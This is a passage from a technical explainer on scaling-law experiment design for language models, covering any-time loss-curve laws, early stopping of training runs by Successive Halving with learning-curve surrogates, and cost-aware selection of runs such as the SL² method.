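The second step estimates from the whole curve, which reduces the effect of noise at the last checkpoint. But each run still supplies only one number to the third step, so five runs with thousands of checkpoints give only five points on the scaling law. The forecast still depends on the number of runs and the range of compute they cover.

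#### How accurate it is

Bu and colleagues fitted the law to mixture-of-experts models with 1.18 billion to 4.16 billion parameters and forecast the whole learning curve of a 7-billion-parameter model. The forecast stayed within 0.5% of the measured validation loss throughout the run, with an average error of 0.16%. The average error rose to 0.71% when they set T_off to zero, and to 1.06% when they also used the irreducible loss as the offset, as Qiu and colleagues had done. This is a short extrapolation, though, because at a fixed number of tokens per parameter the 7-billion-parameter model takes only 2.8 times the compute of the largest model in the fit.

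A second test extrapolated much further, to Microsoft's MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, 80 billion of them active, and was trained on 50 trillion tokens. Bu and colleagues estimated Φ from Microsoft's ladder of smaller models and the first 3 of the large run's 95 checkpoints, all from the first 23% of training. Their forecast extended to about 130 times the compute of the largest model in the ladder. Its error on the remaining checkpoints was 0.34% on average and 0.68% at most, and its error on the final loss was less than 0.3%.

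The level of this forecast came from a scaling law that Microsoft had already published for the ladder,

L(C) = 0.696 + 0.428 · (C/10^22)^(−0.177)

so the test is mainly evidence that the shape of the curve carries over to a very large model. By this law, the final loss is about 0.80, of which only 0.11 is reducible. An error of 0.3% is therefore equivalent to about 14% more compute, which is small for a run this far from the ladder.

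The law fits small models less well. Bu and colleagues applied it to ten public models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, all trained on the same text. Across 11 validation sets, the average deviation was between 0.31% and 1.32%, but the largest was between 3.5% and 6.9%. These deviations come from fitting the law to the models' own curves, so forecasts could be less accurate.

#### When it can fail

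Bu and colleagues recommend models of at least 2 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter, or at least 1 billion parameters at 100 tokens per parameter. A ladder that starts at 0.5 billion may therefore include a few models that do not share the curve. They also recommend lowering both the learning rate and the weight decay in proportion to 1/√T. A run four times as long would use half of each, which keeps ηλT, and therefore τ, the same. Other rules that keep ηλT fixed also preserve the curve's shape.

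Their theory gives a formula for the shared curve:

Φ(x) ∝ P + 1/(S(x) + Q) + R · s(x)

Here s(x) is the learning rate as a share of its peak, S(x) is the total of s up to that point, and P, Q and R are fitted constants. The middle term represents the distance the model still has to cover, and the last represents noise. For the curves to coincide, R, which compares the noise with the distance, has to be nearly the same for every model size. Bu and colleagues say that this is an assumption and does not follow from the theory. In their derivation, R contains a factor of log N, which is 9% larger at 7 billion parameters than at 1 billion, so other quantities have to offset the increase. A developer can check whether R stays nearly constant across the models in the ladder, but has to assume that it does for larger models.

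### What truncated runs can identify

The any-time law shows what a developer can learn by stopping runs early. Suppose every run in a ladder stops at the same fraction x. The losses then follow

L(x,C) = [(1 − Φ(x)) · L_off + Φ(x) · E] + Φ(x)·K · C^(−g)

This has the same form and exponent g as the final law, but the floor is the expression in square brackets and the amplitude is Φ(x)·K. Bu and colleagues fitted such laws at several fractions of training, each with an R² above 0.997.

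A ladder in which every run stops at 30% can therefore give the exponent with 30% of the compute, but not the final loss. It yields one floor and one amplitude, which depend on the four unknowns Φ(0.3), L_off, E and K. Adding more truncated runs makes the estimates of the floor and amplitude more precise but does not separate the four unknowns. Using the whole curve up to 30% does not help either, because it does not show how far the loss falls afterwards.

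Complete small runs supply it. Rearranging the rescaling formula gives the final loss of a run from its loss at x:

L(1) = L_off · (1 − 1/Φ(x)) + L(x)/Φ(x)

At a given x, this is a straight line with the same slope and intercept for every model size. Two complete runs of different sizes determine the line, which then predicts a truncated run's final loss from its loss at x. If the developer fixes the offset in advance, one complete run is enough, as in the sweeps by Bergsma and colleagues. In practice, two runs are too few, because the truncated model is larger and its loss at x lies outside the range of the complete runs. The error from a noisy slope grows with the distance from that range. Additional complete runs reduce this error, and one close in size to the truncated model helps most.

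For the five-rung doubling ladder described earlier, which ends at 8 billion parameters, the savings are as follows.

| Plan | Compute, compared with the full ladder |
|---|---|
| Stop the 8-billion model at 30% | 47% |
| Stop the 8-billion and 4-billion models at 30% | 34% |
| Stop every model at 30% (gives only the exponent) | 30% |
| Replace the 8-billion model with 30% of a 16-billion model | 115% |

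Stopping the 4-billion model as well as the largest saves another 13 percentage points, but the largest complete reference then has only 2 billion parameters, the minimum that Bu and colleagues recommend at this ratio. The last plan uses slightly more compute than the full ladder but extends its range to four times the compute. Since a wider range reduces the error in the slope, extending the range may be a better use of truncation than saving compute.

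Whichever plan the developer picks, the truncated run is at the top of the range, where a run has the most weight in the forecast. For the 8-billion-parameter model, a 0.5% error in the total loss is an error of about 3% in the reducible loss. If the shared curve is slightly wrong at large sizes, repeating the truncated run will reproduce the error.

### Why checkpoint fits pass at 4% and fail at 1%

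The checkpoint fits by Choshen and colleagues had errors of only 4% to 10% for the OPT and Pythia families. A fit that ignores the schedule, the timescale and tokens per parameter can do this well because the total loss changes little after the early phase. By the refitted law, the loss at 30% of a run is 7.8% above its final value for the 1-billion-parameter model in the ladder and 4.3% above it for the 8-billion-parameter model. Even a poor guess at the rest of the curve will be wrong by only part of that, plus whatever the learning-rate decay adds. A 2% error from the schedule is hard to notice when the total error is at least 4%.

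A 2% error is too large when the tolerance is 1%. Tests on the 610-million-parameter models show how much of the error comes from ignoring the shape of the loss curve. When Bergsma and colleagues used one fixed pair of b and q for every run, the average error in the rescaled curves was 3.03%. Letting b depend on the timescale reduced it to 2.08%, and letting q also depend on tokens per parameter reduced it to 1.07%. Fitting b and q separately to each curve reduced it to 0.50%, which is roughly the lowest error their formula can reach. Using more checkpoints cannot remove these errors, because checkpoints at the same fraction of similar runs are all wrong in the same direction.

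A 4% error may be acceptable when choosing between very different recipes, but a developer planning a run of 10^23 FLOPs needs the corrections.

The developer can test these forecasts without training anything new. The 4-billion-parameter model in the ladder has a complete loss curve, so the developer can hide the last 70% of it, forecast the final loss from the smaller models, and compare the forecast with the measured value. If the error is too large for the decision, the developer should train the 8-billion-parameter model to the end.

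## Deciding which models to keep training

So far, we have assumed that the developer knows in advance which models belong in the fit. With a new model family this is often unclear, because a frontier law depends only on the models that reach the lowest loss at some level of compute. The developer can start training many candidates and stop the weak ones early. Schram and colleagues (ICML 2026) tested this on 90 small language models and reported saving up to 98.7% of the compute.

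### The goal and its substitute

Let C_m be the compute that model m receives and B the total budget. Ideally, the developer would choose every C_m to

maximise G(M), subject to ΣC_m ≤ B

where M is the set of models and G(M) measures how well the resulting law fits. But G needs a reference law to compare with, and that law exists only after every model has trained to the end. Even with G in hand, the problem would probably be intractable without further assumptions.

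Schram and colleagues therefore solve the easier problem of finding the model that reaches the lowest loss within the same total budget. This goal needs no reference, because the developer can read each model's loss during training. The search produces learning curves of different lengths, to which they fit the frontier law.

This works only if a search that ends at a low loss also leaves curves that trace the frontier well.

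### Halving, round by round

The search uses Successive Halving, an algorithm for picking the best of many options on a fixed budget. It splits the budget equally between rounds. The number of rounds is the base-2 logarithm of the number of models, rounded up. Each round has three steps:

1. Divide the round's budget equally among the remaining models and continue training them.
2. Rank the models by their current loss.
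3. Keep the better half and stop the rest. Their partial curves stay in the data for the fit.

The pool can shrink by another factor, but Schram and colleagues use 2 in their worked example, which has 20 models and five rounds. With a budget of 10^19 FLOPs, each round gets 2 × 10^18. The last column of the table gives the size of the best model at each level of compute, according to the refitted law from *Chinchilla Scaling*.

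| Round | Models training | Compute per model in this round | Total per model so far | Best size at that total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1 × 10^17 | 1 × 10^17 | 25 million |
| 2 | 10 | 2 × 10^17 | 3 × 10^17 | 43 million |
| 3 | 5 | 4 × 10^17 | 7 × 10^17 | 67 million |
| 4 | 2 | 1 × 10^18 | 1.7 × 10^18 | 106 million |
| 5 | 1 | 2 × 10^18 | 3.7 × 10^18 | 157 million |

Halving gives the last remaining model 37% of the budget. An equal split would give every model 5 × 10^17 FLOPs, so the last model trains about seven times as long under halving.

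### Why plain halving favours small models

The best model size grows with compute. It is about 25 million parameters at the first cut, but 157 million for the surviving model, which will use 37 times as much compute. A model of the right final size therefore looks mediocre at the first cut.

Suppose the 20 candidates are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and the refitted law gives the loss at every point of every run. The first cut keeps the ten smallest models, up to 250 million parameters. The second keeps the five smallest, up to 102 million, and so drops the 146-million-parameter model, which would have reached the lowest final loss. The last remaining model has 72 million parameters and ends at a loss of 3.195. With the same compute, the 146-million-parameter model would have reached 3.143, 1.6% lower.

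Crossing loss curves are less of a problem in hyperparameter search, where halving first became popular. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, used halving to choose hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training. Their analysis gives each run an envelope, the largest gap that can remain between its current loss and its final loss. The ranking of two runs is safe once their envelopes are narrower than half the difference between their final losses. Curves for different settings of one model may happen to cross, but curves for a family of model sizes have to cross, because otherwise a single size would be best at every level of compute.

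The first cut also comes very early in training. Schram and colleagues used a batch of 524,288 tokens and a learning-rate warmup of 715 steps, or 375 million tokens. At 10^17 FLOPs, every model with more than about 44 million parameters is still in this warmup, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters has taken 21 steps. Plain halving therefore makes its largest cut based on the kind of early data that Choshen and colleagues had to discard.

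Bergsma and colleagues note that the team behind Falcon, a family of open models, set the final learning rate by continuing whichever run was doing best after the warmup.

### Predicting the rest of each curve

Schram and colleagues address this by changing how models are ranked. After each round, a surrogate model predicts how each remaining model's curve would continue through the last round, which ends at 3.7 × 10^18 FLOPs in the example. The algorithm keeps the half of the models with the lowest predicted losses. The rest of the algorithm is unchanged, and the fit excludes the predicted parts of the curves.

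Their main surrogate is a multitask Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over curves. Its kernel, a function of two points, sets how strongly the values of the curve at those points vary together. Once some points on a curve are known, the process gives a mean and a variance for every other point. For compute values x and x', the main kernel is

k(x, x') = β^α / (x + x' + β)^α

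with two constants, α and β, to fit (they have nothing to do with the exponents in L(N,D)). The formula comes from averaging over infinitely many exponential decays with different speeds. Curves that follow it change quickly at first and then flatten, as learning curves do.

"Multitask" means that the process models all the curves together. The covariance between the loss of model i at x and the loss of model j at x' is

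B_ij · k(x, x')

where B_ij is a fitted number for how closely the two curves are linked. If a small model's curve has started to flatten and the link to a larger model is strong, the larger model's predicted curve flattens too. Two further terms allow for random noise and give each curve its own level. Schram and colleagues smooth the curves and fit the process to 20 points from each. It does not take model size as an input and learns the links from the curves alone, so it can only predict a run that has already started.

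The other surrogates do use model size. Kadra, Wistuba and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Hyperparameter Optimization*, trained a small neural network that takes the settings of a run and outputs the coefficients of a power law for its learning curve. They trained five such networks from different random starting weights, then used the average of the five as the prediction and their spread as the uncertainty. Schram and colleagues feed in model size instead of settings, and try three formulas for the curve:

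- a power law, a·x^(−b) + c
- an exponential, a·e^(−bx) + c
- the Morgan–Mercer–Flodin function, (ab + c·x^d)/(b + x^d), which goes from a at the start to c in the limit

Fitting a surrogate takes a few minutes at most, which is negligible next to the training.

Most of these parts come from hyperparameter search. Karnin and colleagues proposed Successive Halving in 2013 for a related statistical problem, and Jamieson and Talwalkar applied it to machine learning. The decay kernel comes from *Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization* (Swersky, Snoek and Adams, 2014), which used it to decide when to pause one run and start or resume another. Halving, by contrast, never resumes a model it has dropped. Schram and colleagues rejected the Freeze-Thaw method because it picks runs one at a time, and they wanted to train models in parallel. Halving also leaves open how many candidates to start with. To address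 this, *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) runs several rounds of halving side by side, some with many briefly trained candidates and others with fewer candidates trained for longer. Schram and colleagues argue that splitting a small budget this way would cut short the large models that matter most to the frontier.

### How much the surrogate helps

Schram and colleagues trained their 90 nanoGPT models, which have 8 to 48 layers, in advance. They then ran the algorithms on the stored curves, revealing only as much of each curve as the budget would have allowed. Each setting has 100 trials. In the table, the first number of each pair is for plain halving and the second is for halving with the Gaussian process.

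| Models | Budget (FLOPs) | Saving | Average lowest loss | Loss regret | AbC from the full-data law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10^19 | 94.0% | 3.17 / 3.14 | 0.43 / 0.41 | 0.09 / 0.11 |
| 5 | 10^20 | 75.6% | 2.97 / 2.91 | 0.33 / 0.32 | 0.19 / 0.18 |
| 10 | 10^19 | 97.5% | 3.23 / 3.19 | 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.07 / 0.09 |
| 10 | 10^20 | 86.3% | 3.00 / 2.94 | 0.37 / 0.35 | 0.10 / 0.10 |
| 20 | 10^19 | 98.7% | 3.30 / 3.23 | 0.67 / 0.59 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
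| 20 | 10^20 | 92.9% | 3.03 / 2.99 | 0.39 / 0.36 | 0.07 / 0.08 |

Halving finds much better models than splitting the compute equally among all the models when the budget is small. At 10^19 FLOPs, the lowest loss from an equal split was higher than the lowest loss from halving by an average of 5% with 5 models, 8% with 10 and 11% with 20. At 10^20 FLOPs, the gap was between 0.7% and 3%.

The surrogate adds less. Schram and colleagues report average improvements over plain halving of 2.2% to 2.8%, but those averages cover only the trials in which plain halving missed the best model. Over all 100 trials, the average loss improves by about 1% to 2%. The largest reported improvement is 2.84%, with 20 models and 10^19 FLOPs. In that setting the surrogate beat plain halving in 78 trials, tied in 15 and lost in 7, and the average loss fell from 3.30 to 3.23. That is still worthwhile for a developer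 who wants to keep the model, because the same improvement would otherwise take about 30% more compute under the refitted law.

The choice of trials matters more in the simulated tests, for which Schram and colleagues generated learning curves from Hoffmann and colleagues' law. They drew model sizes from the powers of two between 2^2 and 2^42. The largest improvement, 5.47%, came with 5 models and 10^19 FLOPs. In that setting, the surrogate did better in 14 of the 100 trials and tied in the other 86, and the average loss fell from 3.84 to 3.80, about 1%.

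With 20 nanoGPT models, the ensemble that uses the exponential formula did worse than plain halving in 84 of the 100 trials at 10^19 FLOPs and 90 at 10^20, and its average loss was 0.03 higher at both budgets. Its reported improvements of 1.35% and 1.44% come from averaging over only selected trials. The power-law ensemble beat plain halving in 88 trials with 20 models at the smaller budget, but with 5 models its worst trial ended at a loss 43% above plain halving's. Schram and colleagues think the networks had too few curves to learn from and might do better in larger experiments.

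### Why a better model does not give a better law

Plain halving and halving with a Gaussian process recover the scaling law about equally well. Averaged over the six settings in the table, the AbC from the full-data law is 0.107 for plain halving and 0.112 with the Gaussian process. Measured against the chosen-models law, the Gaussian process did worse in all three settings with 10^19 FLOPs and better in all three with 10^20, by at most 0.04. The AbC typically varied by 0.01 to 0.10 between trials, so a developer who runs the procedure once would not notice the difference.

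Part of the reason is that most runs cover little or none of the scored range, 10^18 to 10^20 FLOPs. With 20 models and a budget of 10^19, 18 of the curves stop before the range begins. The runner-up reaches 1.7 × 10^18 and the survivor 3.7 × 10^18, only 28% of the way through the range on a logarithmic scale, so the law has to be extrapolated over the rest. With ten times the budget, the survivor gets 78% of the way, and the ten models dropped first stop just where the range begins.

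In the worked example, the survivor's curve is below the runner-up's throughout the scored range, so the frontier law is just a straight line along that one curve. Plain halving keeps the 72-million-parameter model, and a line through its losses at 10^18 and 3.7 × 10^18 FLOPs forecasts a loss of 2.554 at 10^20. The true frontier under the refitted law is 2.553. The forecast is this close by luck, because two errors cancel. The model is too small for so much compute, so its curve flattens early, while a law without a floor falls too fast.

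A perfect surrogate would keep the 146-million model. Its curve is steeper over the same stretch, and the line forecasts 2.348, which is 8% too low, so keeping the better model gives a worse law. The real fits used noisy curves and random sets of sizes, so the cancellation would be less exact, but the example fits the pattern at the smaller budget, where the surrogate lowered the loss but raised the AbC from the chosen-models law.

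A developer who wants only the scaling law therefore has little reason to add the surrogate. Schram and colleagues similarly recommend plain halving because it is simple and takes little compute, and the surrogate when the developer also wants to keep the best model. Even with the surrogate, the model kept is far from fully trained, with a regret of 0.59 for 20 models and 10^19 FLOPs.

Some of that gap comes from the learning rate. Each run followed a cosine schedule planned for its full length, so that a stopped run would have the same curve as a finished one until it stopped. This keeps comparisons between models consistent, but the stopped runs' losses are too high, as they are at any intermediate checkpoint on a cosine schedule.

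### What the 98.7% means

In their summary for general readers, Schram and colleagues say that the approach recovers accurate laws while cutting compute by up to 98.7%. That percentage is 1 minus the ratio of the budget to the compute needed to train the same models fully. For 20 models, the budget is 10^19 FLOPs and full training takes 7.7 × 10^20. Splitting the same budget equally among the models would save just as much. The saving also grows with the number of candidates, because each one adds to the compute needed for full training while the budget stays fixed. At 10^19 FLOPs, going from 5 candidates to 20 raises the saving from 94% to 98.7%, but it also raises plain halving's AbC from 0.09 to 0.12.

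Schram and colleagues do not explain why full training takes more compute in the trials with the larger budget. Training 20 randomly drawn models to the end takes 7.7 × 10^20 FLOPs in the trials with the smaller budget and 1.4 × 10^21 in those with the larger one. Since every model trains on 10 billion tokens, the average model must have had about 640 million parameters at the smaller budget and 1.2 billion at the larger. One possible reason is that a survivor has to use 3.7 × 10^19 FLOPs at the larger budget, and a model with fewer than about 620 million parameters would finish its 10 billion tokens before using that much. If the trials left such models out, the two budgets were tested on different pools of models. That might also explain why, with 5 models, the AbC doubled when the budget was ten times larger.

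Schram and colleagues compare the equal split with halving on the lowest loss reached, but not on the fitted law, in either the main results or the appendices. The most important missing number is the AbC of a law fitted after an equal split. With 20 models and 10^19 FLOPs, an equal split would stop every run at 5 × 10^17, below the scored range, so halving would probably give the better law. With 10^20 FLOPs the outcome is less clear, because all 20 curves would reach 5 × 10^18, and a frontier drawn from 20 models of many sizes may be a better basis for a line than one drawn from the few that survive halving.

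Studies of hyperparameter search show why the simple baseline matters:

- *Stopping every run at the same point.* Egele, Mohr and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness Of Early Discarding After One Epoch*, compared halving and two kinds of curve prediction with training every candidate for the same number of passes over the data. They tried 200 random settings for each task and trained the best three to the end. Halving and prediction added little or nothing, and a single pass was often enough to choose well.
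- *Predicting curves with a Gaussian process.* Lin, Mayoraz and colleagues (2025), in *Successive Halving with Learning Curve Prediction via Latent Kronecker Gaussian Processes*, tested halving with and without predictions on models that estimate whether people will click on an advertisement. The predictions were competitive. But the process needed 8 to 64 complete learning curves to learn from, and the same compute gave better results when plain halving used it to keep more finalists.

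Both studies compared settings for small networks rather than language models of different sizes, so the candidates' curves were less likely to cross. Egele and colleagues' results especially may not carry over, because plain halving makes mistakes in a scaling family when each model is judged from one short look. Lin and colleagues also waited until every run was 10% complete before the first cut. A developer fitting a scaling law could delay the first cut until the warmup is over, but would have to start with fewer models.

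Jamieson and Talwalkar's theory also suggests that halving has little advantage in small pools. In their example with evenly spaced final losses, an equal split needs compute in proportion to n², where n is the number of candidates, while about 4n·log2(n) is enough for halving. With 1,000 candidates, halving needs about 1/25 as much compute. With 20, it needs about 350 units, compared with 400 for the equal split. Real curves differ from this example, and halving clearly found lower losses than the equal split at small budgets. But the large speed-ups in hyperparameter search came partly from searching much larger pools.

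### Extending the curves after the search

After the last round, the developer can also use the surrogate to predict how every curve continues, and then fit the law to the extended curves instead of only the observed parts. This addresses the problem of reach.

Schram and colleagues tested this on simulated curves for 20 Transformer models, generated from a law of the form L(N,D). They scored the results over the range from 10^14 to 10^20.7 FLOPs. Over 10 trials, the average AbC fell from 5.84 to 0.51 with a budget of 10^18 FLOPs, from 3.88 to 0.36 with 10^19, and from 2.17 to 0.00 with 10^20.

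Such large gains are unlikely with real runs, because the simulated curves come from one smooth formula. The formula has no warmup or learning rate, so the surrogate never has to predict the late drop in loss that a decaying learning rate produces. An error that rounds to 0.00 mainly shows that the Gaussian process can reproduce a simple formula when given enough data from it. Testing on the nanoGPT curves would have been natural, but Schram and colleagues did not report doing so.

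They also fitted laws to the upper and lower confidence limits of the predictions, and say the true law probably lies between the two. They do not report how often it did. The limits barely tightened as the budget grew. At the three budgets, the AbC was 0.62, 0.48 and 0.53 for the upper limit and 0.49, 0.45 and 0.38 for the lower limit.

Scaling collapse captures the late drop, so it might extrapolate training curves more reliably. But it would not work on these 90 models, because their tokens per parameter differ and they all used the same learning rate despite their different sizes. A developer who wants to combine pruning with collapse has to plan the runs for it before the first one starts.

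### Spending the same budget on a ladder

Schram and colleagues designed their method for a developer with no prior information about the model family, but developers usually have some. Published scaling laws give a rough idea of the best model size at each level of compute, and a developer can use one to skip the search.

With 10^19 FLOPs, a developer could train three models to completion, using 4.8 × 10^17, 1.9 × 10^18 and 7.6 × 10^18 FLOPs. Under the refitted law, the best sizes for these budgets are about 55, 110 and 230 million parameters. The largest model would train twice as far as the model that survives halving, and each run could lower its learning rate on schedule. If the published law were wrong and the best size for the largest run were half of what the developer chose, that run's loss would be only about 1.2% too high. The three runs would not reveal that mistake, but a pool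 of 20 sizes might. The developer could compromise by training a small pool at a low budget to find the best size there, then spending most of the compute on a ladder that starts from that size.

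## Choosing which runs to pay for

A ladder designed from a published law fixes every run in advance. A developer can also choose runs one at a time, using each result to decide what to train next. The developer starts with a list of candidate runs whose compute is known beforehand, usually estimated as 6ND. The list leaves out the target region, the runs that the law has to predict, because they take too much compute. Li and colleagues study this problem when the developer knows the law's formula and only has to estimate its constants, and Meng and colleagues study it when the developer has to find the formula too.

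### What one more run is worth

Optimal experimental design is the branch of statistics that deals with where to take measurements. Its standard criteria aim at different errors. D-optimal design picks the run that most reduces the joint uncertainty about all the constants in the formula, which is the run whose result the current fit predicts least confidently. V-optimal design picks the run that most reduces the uncertainty of the predictions in the target region. A new run x lowers the variance of the prediction for a target t by

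cov(x, t)² / (σ² + var(x))

Here var(x) is the variance of the current prediction for the new run, cov(x, t) measures how strongly the errors of the two predictions vary together, and σ² is the random variation of a single run. The developer can evaluate the formula before paying for the new run because it does not include the run's result.

Under the same straight-line law with a known floor, a forecast at 10^22 FLOPs from one run each at 10^18, 10^18.5 and 10^19 FLOPs has a variance of 24.8s², where s is the standard deviation of the random variation in one run. The table shows how much a fourth run would reduce this variance, in units of s², and that reduction divided by a power of the run's compute, measured in units of 10^18 FLOPs.

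| Fourth run (FLOPs) | Fall in variance | Divided by cost^0.25 | Divided by cost^0.4 | Divided by cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 (repeat) | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 10^19 (repeat) | 8.0 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| 10^19.5 | 16.1 | 6.8 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| 10^20 | 20.1 | 6.4 | 3.2 | 0.2 |

A developer who ignores cost would train the largest run, and one who divides the variance reduction by the full cost would repeat the smallest. Dividing by the cost raised to a power between 0 and 1 is a compromise. With an exponent of 0.4, which Li and colleagues use, a run that costs ten times as much has to reduce the variance 2.5 times as much to be equally attractive. In this example, 0.4 still favours repeating the smallest run, while 0.25 favours the run at 10^19.5. Repeating a small run cannot show whether the scaling trend curves, and Li and colleagues avoid repeats partly because their method can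 select each candidate only once.

### Keeping several fits at once

A straight line has one best fit, but fitting a formula with a floor and several powers often gives different constants depending on where the optimizer starts. In one test, Li and colleagues fitted a formula for the effect of learning rate and batch size to the cheapest 12% of the available runs, from 2,048 starting points. The fits formed many separate clusters, and those with low error on the cheap runs often had high error on the expensive ones. Mlodozeniec and Frei found the same problem in fits that use every run.

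The classic criteria work from a single fit and ignore this source of uncertainty. The method of Li and colleagues, SL² (short for "Scaling Laws, Spend Less"), keeps all the plausible fits and chooses runs as follows:

1. *Warm start.* Train the cheapest 2.5p candidates, where p is the number of constants in the formula.
2. *Refit.* Fit the formula to the results so far from 64 starting points.
3. *Group.* Put fits that make nearly the same predictions for the target region into one group, even if their constants differ. Keep the best-fitting member of each group.
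4. *Weight.* Give each remaining fit a weight that depends on how well it matches the results so far.
5. *Buy.* For each remaining candidate, estimate how much its result would reduce the uncertainty in the target region, divide by cost^0.4, and train the candidate with the highest score.
6. *Repeat* steps 2 to 5 until the budget runs out.

The uncertainty in step 5 is the average over the target runs of

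Σ w_k·v_k + Σ w_k·(f_k − f̄)²

where w_k is the weight of fit k, f_k is its prediction, v_k is the variance of that prediction if fit k is the right one, and f̄ is the weighted average of all the predictions. The first sum is the within-fit part and the second is the between-fit part.

Suppose that two equally weighted fits forecast losses of 2.00 and 2.10 for the target, each with a standard deviation of 0.02. The within-fit variance is 0.0004 and the between-fit variance is 0.0025, so 86% of the total variance comes from not knowing which fit is right. Suppose also that the fits predict losses of 2.50 and 2.53 for one of the candidate runs. If repeated runs vary by 0.008, the result will almost certainly favour one fit strongly, and most of the between-fit variance will disappear. A candidate for which both fits predict the same loss would do little to show which is right, however much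 it cost. The result isn't known in advance, so SL² averages over the results that are possible under the current fits.

The weights can favor the wrong fit. In Li and colleagues' version, a fit's weight is proportional to its mean squared error raised to the power −n/(2T), where n is the number of runs so far and T is a setting that softens the differences. With 30 runs and T = 1, a fit whose squared error is 5% higher gets about half the weight. Most of the early runs are cheap, so a fit that matches small models slightly better can get most of the weight, even if another fit would have been right at scale.

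Choosing a run takes almost no compute. On the task with the most candidates, one decision took 1.26 seconds on average, and refitting accounted for about 90% of that.

### Results on 65 laws

Li and colleagues tested SL² on eight collections of finished runs, with 65 formulas in total. When the method selects a run, it is charged the run's cost and then receives the recorded result. The collections contain between 36 and 2,702 candidate runs, and the target regions contain between 7 and 120. Li and colleagues compared SL² with D-optimal and V-optimal design, which use the same warm start and also divide by cost^0.4. They also compared it with three simple rules, which pick a run at random, pick the cheapest run, or pick at random with a preference for cheap runs.

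The table shows the R² on the target region, clipped to between −1 and 1 and averaged over the eight tasks. The budgets are 1%, 5% and 10% of the full-pool cost for six tasks, and 20%, 35% and 50% for the other two, where the runs differ less in cost.

| Method | Smallest budget | Middle budget | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL² | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| V-optimal design | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
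| D-optimal design | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Random, preferring cheap runs | −0.32 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Random | −0.46 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Cheapest first | −0.51 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| All runs (100% of the cost) | | | 0.71 |

The biggest gain comes from choosing runs that are informative about the target. Keeping several fits adds much less. V-optimal design uses only one fit, and its average R² is never more than 0.04 below that of SL², which keeps several. When Li and colleagues removed each part of the uncertainty from the score in turn, removing the within-fit part hurt more. Several fits helped most where the formula had many competing solutions. For one of the learning-rate formulas, SL² reached an R² of 0.71 with 5% of the cost, compared with 0.57 for V-optimal design and 0.16 for D-optimal design. A developer with a simpler formula could reasonably use V-optimal design, which needs no grouping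 or weights.

The exact settings matter little once the budget is large enough. At the largest budget, the average R² was 0.80 with a cost exponent of 0.25, 0.76 with an exponent of 0, and 0.68 with an exponent of 1. At the smallest budget, ignoring cost (an exponent of 0) gave −0.35, because a few expensive runs used up the budget. Warm starts of 1 to 5p runs gave final scores between 0.77 and 0.79.

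The claim that SL² needs about 10% of the cost applies to six of the eight tasks. On those six, its score averaged 0.80 at 10% of the cost, against about 0.75 for a fit to all the runs. On the vocabulary size task, SL² reached 0.96 with 1% of the cost. But on the smallest task, which has 36 candidates, the warm start alone takes 1.6% of the full cost, and at 1% every method scored −1.

Results were worst on the task about learning rate and batch size. SL² had an average R² of −0.66 at 1% of the budget, no better than random choice (−0.65), and only 0.22 at 10%. Yet the paper's opening figure presents this task as a success, because the predicted best settings for a model with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens reach the low-loss region within 1% of the budget. Both results can be true because the figure shows where the loss is lowest for one model, while R² measures how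 well the level of the loss is predicted across 117 target runs, averaged over ten formulas. A law that predicts too high a loss everywhere can still have its minimum in the right place. But the figure is one example, and the averages give no reason to expect the same result from another formula.

On this task, the choice of formula matters more than the choice of runs. With all 2,702 runs in the fit, the ten formulas had R² values from −0.99 to 0.75. Li and colleagues also gave their methods an advantage that most developers lack. For six of the tasks, they used the ten top-scoring formulas on the leaderboard of SLDBench, an earlier benchmark, but a developer who studies a new architecture has no such leaderboard. They left out one task because its formulas fitted badly even with every run.

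### Why fewer runs can beat all of them

At the largest budget, SL² did better than a fit to the entire pool, 0.79 against 0.71. More data should help if the formula is right, but if it is slightly wrong, least squares finds the best compromise over all the runs, most of which are typically small and far from the target.

In the earlier example of a slightly curved law, a straight line through the five runs from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOPs gave a forecast at 10^22 that missed by 8.5k, where k is the strength of the curve, and had a random error of 1.95s. Leaving out the two smallest runs reduces the miss to 6.1k but raises the random error to 3.6s. The three remaining runs give the better forecast whenever k is above about 0.5s. Leaving out the two runs saves only 3% of the compute, so almost all of the benefit is in accuracy.

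Expensive runs are not necessarily better. Li and colleagues fitted the same formulas separately to the cheapest half and the most expensive half of each pool. The table compares these fits with SL² at its largest budget. Asterisks mark the tasks with budgets of up to 50%.

| Task | SL² | All runs | Cheapest half | Most expensive half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate and batch size | 0.22 | 0.04 | −0.89 | 0.24 |
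| Mix of text domains* | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Vocabulary size | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Parallel copies of the input | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Number of experts | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Repeated training text | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Sparsity* | 0.53 | 0.37 | −0.67 | 0.48 |
| Farseer | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| Average | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.61 |

The high-compute half of the runs did better on average than the low-compute half, but much worse than the full pool on the tasks about vocabulary size and the number of experts in a mixture-of-experts model. These tasks vary something besides scale, and half the pool probably shows too little of that variation. SL² did better than the high-compute half on six of the eight tasks. It also used far less compute, because the high-compute half accounts for nearly all the compute in most of these pools.

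Li and colleagues name two further limits. SL² chooses each run by optimizing only one step ahead, not over the whole budget. It may also fail if the loss changes abruptly at a scale beyond those of the candidate runs and the formula does not allow for such a change.

### When each run also needs good settings

In most of these tasks, the developer fits the recorded loss of each run. For a frontier law, the developer also has to pay to search over training settings at each scale.

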